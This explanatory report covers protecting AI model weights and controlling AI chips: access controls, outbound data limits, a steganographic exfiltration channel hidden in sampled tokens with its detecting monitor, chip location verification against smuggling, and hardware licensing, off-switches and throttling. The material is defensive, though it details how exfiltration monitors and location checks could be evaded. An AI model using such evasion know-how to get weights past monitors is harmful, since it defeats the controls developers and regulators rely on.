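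Protecting weights also requires controls on employees. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, so bribing or tricking one person is not enough to gain access. Staff devices run only approved software, and employees with privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. This makes stolen credentials like those used against Fireworks AI less useful, but it does not stop an intruder who is already working from a machine inside the network.

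These are four of the ten controls that Anthropic listed in February and repeated in August. It is hard to judge how well they work because the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the August version, without showing which six.

Two-person approval also covers only people who request access. The servers that run the model for customers load the weights automatically, so an intruder who controls one of them does not need approval. The remedy is a machine that can run a model but has no command for exporting the weights. It would accept a prompt and return an answer, much as an HSM accepts a message and returns a signature. A TEE that runs one small, fixed program comes close to this today.

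Such a machine suits a finished model better than one in development, because researchers need to retrain models, inspect them and find out why they fail. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected this to become less common.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are enormous compared with the answers a model gives, so a developer can make theft slow by limiting how much data leaves the building. The time needed to send a model out is

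time = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ bytes sent per second.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 gigabytes per second, an attacker could copy the whole model in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take about 11.6 days.

Honest customers might hardly notice the slower rate. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so 1 megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens per second, enough to send 5,000 people answers at 50 tokens per second each. A large provider needs more capacity, and Rinberg and colleagues use the example of one that sends out about a terabyte a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal the model in a day.

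The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of the whole site. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabyte per second, and each sent a different part of the model, the theft would take 100 seconds. A thief could also send a less precise copy, stored at half a byte per parameter, in half the time. The 11.6-day delay helps only if the developer notices the leak and acts on it in that time. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

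### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Even the strictest limit has to let answers through, and an intruder who controls the server can hide data in them. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, the intruder can send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account collects the answers and recovers the bits. The text looks normal, so it easily evades filters that search for strange output.

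Rinberg and colleagues' defence works because the software derives the seemingly random choice of each token from a starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the same seed, prompt and weights should get the same token. The developer logs all its prompts, answers and seeds, and a separate, isolated server recomputes a secret random sample of them. If the tokens differ by too much, the security team investigates. Checking takes less computing time than answering because the checker already has the full answer and can process every position at once.

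The match is never perfect because GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with server load. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of positions. An intruder can hide data in these near-ties, but in few other places.

The argument for a limit on the leak is simple. Suppose the checker would accept any of *Aₜ* different tokens at position *t*. The intruder's choice at that position can then carry at most log₂ *Aₜ* bits, and an entire answer can carry at most

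log₂ *A₁* + log₂ *A₂* + … + log₂ *Aₙ* bits.

An intruder can't send any data through a position in the output where only one token is acceptable, and can send at most one bit where two are, however they encode it. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the intruder can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

An intruder could try to beat that average by searching for answers with unusually many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues proved a limit only slightly above 0.02, assuming that the accomplice does not know the seed, each random number depends on the tokens already sent, and the intruder has time to try only a few alternatives. They also treated near-ties as independent of one another, and they acknowledge that a carefully chosen prompt might produce more of them. Their other formula, for servers that must commit to each token before receiving the next random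 number, is meant to be stricter, but it gives 0.86 bits per token with the same figures, so it seems to contain a mistake.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5%, so stealing a terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms a security team would have to follow up. The scheme assumes that the intruder can't alter the logs, reach the checking server or get the weights out another way, such as through a timing side channel.

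### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine many slightly suspicious tokens into a decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. In the paper's tests, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so an alarm on every mismatch would be useless. The paper's monitor instead measures how close the two competing tokens were, because rounding can explain a mismatch between nearly equal tokens but is a poor explanation when one was well ahead.

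The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets from earlier answers. It runs seven such scores, with different definitions of "suspicious", and averages them.

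On honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who has no advantage, and whose chance of ever reaching 200 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 200. The monitor therefore raises the alarm at 200. The chance that *q* is too low adds another 0.5%, so the risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds only if the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were when the developer estimated *q*. Customers change what they ask about all the time, so a developer would have to recalibrate.

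Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting. Only some of the simulated attackers knew the seed and could restrict themselves to near-ties.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: bits leaked per token | Median answers until alarm | Attacker with the seed: bits leaked per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
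| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attacker who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms. Its success against attackers who had the seed depended on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce more honest mismatches at wide gaps, which makes an attacker harder to detect. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the token rule from Rinberg and colleagues' earlier paper as an alarm, it flagged at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attacker who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed the rule as a complete alarm, and their limit on how much can leak does not depend on it.

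Stealing a whole model at the undetected rates would still be very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model takes about 260 trillion tokens. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need almost three years to send that many, even with hidden data in every answer. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, so developers should keep such keys off the machines that answer customers, as far as they can.

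### Weights tied to particular chips

If each AI chip has its own certified key, a developer can encrypt a model so that only approved chips can open it. The developer encrypts the weights once, then encrypts the key that decrypts them separately for each approved chip. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but it is unusable on other hardware.

Brundage and colleagues suggested a stricter scheme in 2018, in which a chip would transfer a model only if it deleted its own copy. The first chip would check the second chip's attestation, encrypt the weights for it, erase its own key and send a signed confirmation, after which the second chip could start. Erasing the key too early would lose the model if the transfer failed, while waiting would leave two copies for a while. Somebody could also restore the first chip from a saved state, so the chip would need a counter that nobody can turn back.

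Engineers could probably solve these problems, but companies need more than one copy, so a quota is more practical. The developer would issue keys for a set number of chips, add or withdraw chips as needed, and still control how many working copies exist.

No AI chip on the market is known to enforce deletion before copying. The closest products are GPUs with confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100. With these, a developer can already release a model's decryption key only to chips on an approved list, as long as nobody forges the attestation.

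One successful extraction permanently defeats both schemes. Decrypted weights are ordinary numbers that any suitable chip can use, so revoking the broken chip's key does not disable the copy. Film studios had the same problem with Blu-ray discs. After hackers extracted keys from software players in 2007, the industry could block those keys on new discs but could not disable the copies already made.

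The risk also grows with the number of chips. If each of *n* chips has an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 chips and a 1 in 10,000 chance for each, that is about 63%. A flaw shared by all the chips would be worse. Keeping the best model in a few guarded buildings lowers the risk, while sending encrypted copies to customers' own servers raises it a great deal.

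Protection that eventually breaks still has some value because it delays thieves. A commercial rival gains little from a model that is two years out of date. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after its owner has replaced it, so two years of protection does less to prevent that kind of misuse.

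## Checking where AI chips are

Encrypting a model so that only approved chips can run it does not stop people from smuggling chips to train or run their own models. Export controls aim to prevent this smuggling, but officials can enforce the controls only if they know where chips go after a sale.

### How chips go missing

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026).

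Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at about 100,000, but its range ran from tens of thousands to one million, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). A newer estimate puts the total for 2024 and 2025 above 450,000, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). That many chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

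The estimates vary so much because they start from known cases, and nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times if 90% does.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely pathways: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips that US authorities were already examining.

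A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and this long chain helps smugglers. In a typical scheme, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew of a plan to divert them, although they are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

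The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign sites. It has a small budget and outdated technology. Even an inspector who gets into a data centre may not know what should be there, because the bureau's records show how many chips a company has received over time and most companies do not have to keep a log of what they hold now.

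Inspectors can also be shown fake servers. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging a scheme to display non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. I-Connect007, a trade site retelling a Reuters investigation, reports that the authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments, but that people involved in diversion say they search for them.

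### Timing a reply

A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to measure how long the reply takes. Ping-based location verification uses that time to calculate the maximum distance between the two computers, since no signal travels faster than light.

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in remote attestation, and sends back the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Unlike an ordinary ping, this exchange protects against answers that the owner prepared in advance or sent from a different computer.

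The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2.

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. Signals travel at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre and at most 300,000 km per second anywhere. A cautious verifier uses the higher speed and subtracts only the shortest time the chip could take to sign, or nothing. Using too low a speed or subtracting too much time would make the chip seem closer than it is.

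Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds. With nothing subtracted, the chip is at most

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A reply from Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and at least 26 through fibre.

Timing also helps detect a dummy server that forwards an inspector's random number to the real machine in China, because the extra distance delays the reply.

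A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be far away, the network might be congested, or the owner might have held the answer back. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a slow reply is no evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region. A landmark in Beijing could be used to detect a chip in China that replies quickly, but to prove that a chip is not in China, its owner has to show that it is close to a landmark outside China.

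With several landmarks, each reply places the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An owner who delays the replies makes the circles bigger, perhaps until they cover the whole globe. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat an implausibly wide area as a warning sign. Network congestion can also delay replies, so it helps to repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to limit how far away the chip can be.

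The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, and light takes about 0.9 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. A chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a landmark in the city within that time to prove that it was not in China. Delays in the data centre's network could use up much of that time. A system meant to catch smuggling therefore needs landmarks close to where companies say their chips are.

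### Why GPS is a poor substitute

GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the signals that reached it. An owner can fake those signals with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

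GPS also works badly indoors. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, as Cockfield (2026) explains in *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*. The signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

A chip could instead report which phone masts or wifi routers it can detect, but that would usually require adding an antenna, and an owner could still fake the readings. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines sold to the same customer regularly check that the others are still nearby. This could detect someone removing a few machines, but not moving all of them together.

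### Costs and trials

Brass and Aarne concluded that chipmakers could add ping-based verification through software alone. They estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They expected it to locate chips to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks. They also used real ping data from Japan and China to show how a regulator might check an owner's claim about where its chips are.

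Later figures from the same institute are higher. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Ansari, summarising Brass and Aarne, mentions only "several dozen" landmarks. A system that covers just the main smuggling routes would need fewer servers than a global one, and renting them from cloud companies could be cheaper than building them. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion of chips that reached China in three months, but it covers only the servers, not the investigators who would have to follow up the results.

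Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google's cloud. The H100 already contains the signing key, so Nvidia would mainly need to update the chip's firmware. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). This is easier because Google controls the buildings and networks and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

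### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

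Avellar and Grunewald, writing at about the same time, rated the effectiveness of several of the same methods. They were more optimistic about asking customers to send in randomly chosen chips at short notice, which is similar to what CSET calls mail-in inspection.

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
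| Ping-based verification | High | Yes |
| Sending in randomly chosen chips | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| GPS | Not rated | No |

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more than pings in any of them. These results come from a model rather than a working system, but pings can be expected to be cheaper because one landmark can check thousands of chips every day, while each inspection requires people to travel to a site.

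CSET concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. The researchers also thought the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that distance adds only a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip. This accuracy is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from another across town, so a company could move chips from an approved building to an unapproved one nearby without changing the result much. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A customer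 in China could still rent a correctly placed chip in Malaysia over the internet.

CSET recommends starting with flexible rules. Companies would choose their own methods for a trial period, after which BIS could require the ones that worked best. A single organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be and be responsible for reporting any that are missing, even after a chip has changed hands several times. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An independent operator certified by BIS should run the landmarks, because a chipmaker that ran them would be checking up on its own customers.

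### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install to monitor their chips across data centres. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. It assesses where the chips are by combining reports from the servers with the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

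On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Earlier that month, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and apply new US rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

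Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025, if the higher estimate is right. Smugglers also have no reason to install the tool, so requiring it matters more than how many companies volunteer. If Nvidia refused to supply companies that would not report, a cloud company that wanted more chips would have a reason not to divert the ones it had. But Nvidia has not said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

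The rule also has gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so it would not directly cover a university or a shell company that buys servers through a reseller. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News, although the H100 can also sign attestation reports. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Because Nvidia supplies the tool and its customers produce the evidence, the arrangement lacks the independent operator that CSET wanted.

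### The dispute over feasibility

Chip companies have publicly doubted that they could meet a legal requirement to track their products. In July 2025, industry groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the proposed Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

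Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. He recalls its representatives responding to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

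Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account warrants some caution, but Nvidia's actions support it. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require overseas cloud providers to use a tool that checks location. That makes it difficult to argue that the basic technology is infeasible.

The complaint that it is untested is stronger. A demonstration on H100s shows that a chip can sign a number and a server can time the reply, but not how well the system would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. But six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have backed the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to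 Thwart China*. Both sides have commercial interests, since chipmakers fear losing foreign customers and tracking companies might gain work.

### Chips that do not answer

The easiest way for a smuggler to avoid answering pings is to keep the chips offline, which is possible even for a whole cluster because training a model does not require an internet connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Much of the smuggling happens before anyone installs the chips, and a chip diverted on the way to its first owner may never respond to a landmark.

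A chip's failure to respond is still useful information if someone knows that the chip should be responding. This is why Brass and Aarne proposed a central register of chips and CSET wants one organisation to keep track of where each chip belongs. Without a register, the system would only check chips whose owners chose to take part.

Legitimately used chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no outside connection. If a register contained a million chips and 1% failed to respond for harmless reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. They would need to look for patterns instead, such as a large order that never came online or hundreds of chips that stopped responding on the same day.

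### Stolen keys and relayed replies

A smuggler could also copy a chip's private key, move the chip to China and leave a cheap computer behind to answer location checks in its place. The computer would reply quickly and with valid signatures. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip and advanced laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key.

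Extracting keys would be difficult on a large scale. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys, unless one flaw exposed them all, and the chips would still have to work afterward.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of keys. In their test, many parts of a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so forms a fingerprint. The maker records each chip's fingerprints before selling it. A landmark later sends a random number that changes how the race runs, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

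In a test on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when the better of two runs was used. The researchers acknowledge that it needs testing on many more chips, at different temperatures and after the chips have been moved. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip or speed up the test.

Timing may be the larger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and every millisecond of uncertainty can add as much as 150 km to the possible distance. If an owner could finish the test 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide 4,350 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A fingerprint that takes this long could help confirm which chip is responding, but locating the chip would require a much faster exchange.

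A relay does not need the key, and the verifier can detect it by timing only if the detour takes longer than the time limit. Brass and Aarne warn that if the verifier bases this limit on the typical speed of internet traffic, an adversary can gain time by using dark fibre, a private cable without the usual congestion and indirect routing. Calculating the limit from the speed of light removes this advantage, but the landmark must then be close enough for chips at their declared locations to answer in time.

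### Sending someone to look

The systems proposed by CSET and by Avellar and Grunewald both use pings to decide where to send inspectors. They would ping chips continuously and flag any that didn't reply or replied suspiciously slowly. A video call might settle some cases, although an owner could stage one or use AI to fake the video. Inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites and the riskiest customers.

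Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a customer has diverted a fifth of a large order, a random sample of 10 serial numbers will include at least one missing chip about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. This works only if the inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves from a reliable list.

Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to confirm the identity of their guides, look for altered labels and check that the machines work. These steps would have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case much harder. Better still, inspectors could disconnect a server from outside networks before having its chips sign a random number, so that a dummy server could not get the signature from chips in China.

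Few people are available to do this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close the gap in its resources. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to carry out some of the inspections, but no such scheme exists yet. Tracking chips through foreign companies' records and buildings may also be impractical without formal agreements with the governments of the countries where they operate.

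## Licensing, metering and switching off chips

Location checks and inspections can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop or slow down unless an authority keeps approving their use. A smuggled chip would become nearly useless within days or weeks, even if nobody found it.

Two American think tanks proposed licensing chips in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* described "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and a hardened security module that would block any unlicensed chip. RAND called its version offline licensing. According to Ansari, a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired.

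### How a licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker might add to existing chips with a firmware update. This version stops the chip completely instead of slowing it to 1%.

Each licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles. Nvidia's A100 runs at about 1.41 billion cycles per second, so on that chip the licence would last

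10¹⁵ ÷ (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds, or about 8.2 days.

The process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the chip's ID to the regulator, by email or through a website. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its private key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence has the right chip ID and a higher number than any licence it has used before, so that nobody can use one twice.
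3. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the clock ticks.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to calculate.
5. An approved owner will normally have loaded the next licence already, so work continues. To cut an owner off, the regulator simply stops issuing licences.

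A licence is a file, so an approved owner can carry it to a chip that has no internet connection. A smuggler can avoid location checks by keeping a cluster offline, but the chips' licences would still run out. The regulator could also require a location check before renewing a licence.

Petrie's meter measures time by counting clock cycles, whatever the chip is doing. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because a chip with several clocks can compare the clocks to detect tampering. Nvidia's H100 can also count arithmetic operations, which a licence could limit. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the operation counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

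### Who holds the keys

Petrie would give the signing key to a regulator, because a chipmaker might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity from refusing. The chipmaker could still deliver the signed licences from its servers. The chip could require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group, so that a single stolen key would be useless.

The chipmaker would still hold the key that signs firmware, and new firmware could leave out the licence check. Anyone who stole that key, or bribed an employee to sign altered firmware, would not need a licence.

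An owner might also try to reinstall older firmware that predates licensing. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up, and according to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 has it. But this only works once the owner has installed the new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade a smuggler, so chips that smugglers already have would keep working without licences.

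Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover 100 licences of 8.2 days, or about 2.2 years. Longer licences would make the memory last longer, but they would also let a stolen chip keep working for longer. Owners could also stockpile licences, and one with ten spare could continue for almost 12 weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making chips prove by remote attestation that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

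Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and that chipmakers might deploy the system within a year. CNAS, which wanted stronger protection against physical attack, estimated that the work would take 18 months to four years. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker can defeat a firmware licence by bypassing a single check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block does a simple task that the chip needs, such as sending data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block without a licence stops doing its task, which ruins the chip's results. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without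 damaging the circuits around them.

A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. It generates a random 128-bit number with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably. This takes only about 70 transistors. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of governments. The authoriser signs each number and returns the signatures, which serve as licences. Each block checks the signature on its number, increases its allowance and subtracts one for every operation it performs.

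The random number prevents reuse of an old signature, which works only if the block generates the same number again. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where every block needs two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences (his own total is ten times too high), so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶.

Most of a block's transistors check the signature. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need

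10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip.

The number of transistors only roughly indicates area, and Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout. But even doubling the size of every block would bring the total to only 1%. Ansari sees a physical weakness, because the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

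The authoriser might have more difficulty. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Petrie wants the signing keys kept in hardware security modules, so the authoriser would need many modules, or a way for one signature to cover many blocks.

The factory would build the authoriser's public key into the pattern of the circuit, where nobody could replace it. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who read out an entire block would learn only a public key. TEE.fail, by contrast, extracted private attestation keys from Intel's processors. However, because the public key is fixed, no update could make existing chips reject the matching private key if it leaked. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

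Ten thousand copies of one design would also share its flaws. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on each chip, including some that don't rely on public-key signatures, which quantum computers might break. One design uses no cryptography. The factory gives the block 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 of them that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an attacker might know half the bits and need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence. If the block enforced a delay of one second per guess, the guesses would take about a year.

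Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A state is harder to stop because it might have people inside the design company or the factory. He proposes that auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. This could reveal a backdoor but would not fix the chips already sold.

### Limiting the links between chips

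Another approach leaves each chip working at full speed but makes it hard to combine thousands of them. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. Under RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal, a chip would have fast links only to an approved group of chips, called a pod, and slow links to all other chips. Ansari also describes a proposal that began with a US government request for comment and would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

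Suppose two pods are training a trillion-parameter model and must exchange an update of two bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes. Over one link at 1 gigabyte per second, the exchange takes 33 minutes. Ordinary training may need one after every step, which would make it impractically slow. But if the limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 100 chips could divide the update among 100 links and finish in 20 seconds. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

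This scheme requires no renewals, so it can't shut down a hospital by accident. But it doesn't stop anyone from running a stolen or open-weight model that fits in one pod. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a limit built into a chip has to hold for years while these methods improve.

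### Slowing AI work on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), from Princeton University, proposes four ways to slow an AI chip without shutting it down, for cases where an AI agent might be dangerous but nobody is sure. All four restrict the chip's memory, because much of an AI chip's work is moving data. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip uses, by shrinking it, delaying its responses or making it respond less often. The fourth restricts access to "shared memory", a smaller store inside each of the chip's processing units.

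A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. These two phases use memory differently, so they respond to different controls.

| Control at its strongest setting | Performance lost while reading the prompt | Performance lost while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
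| L2 replies cut to one-eighth of their usual rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

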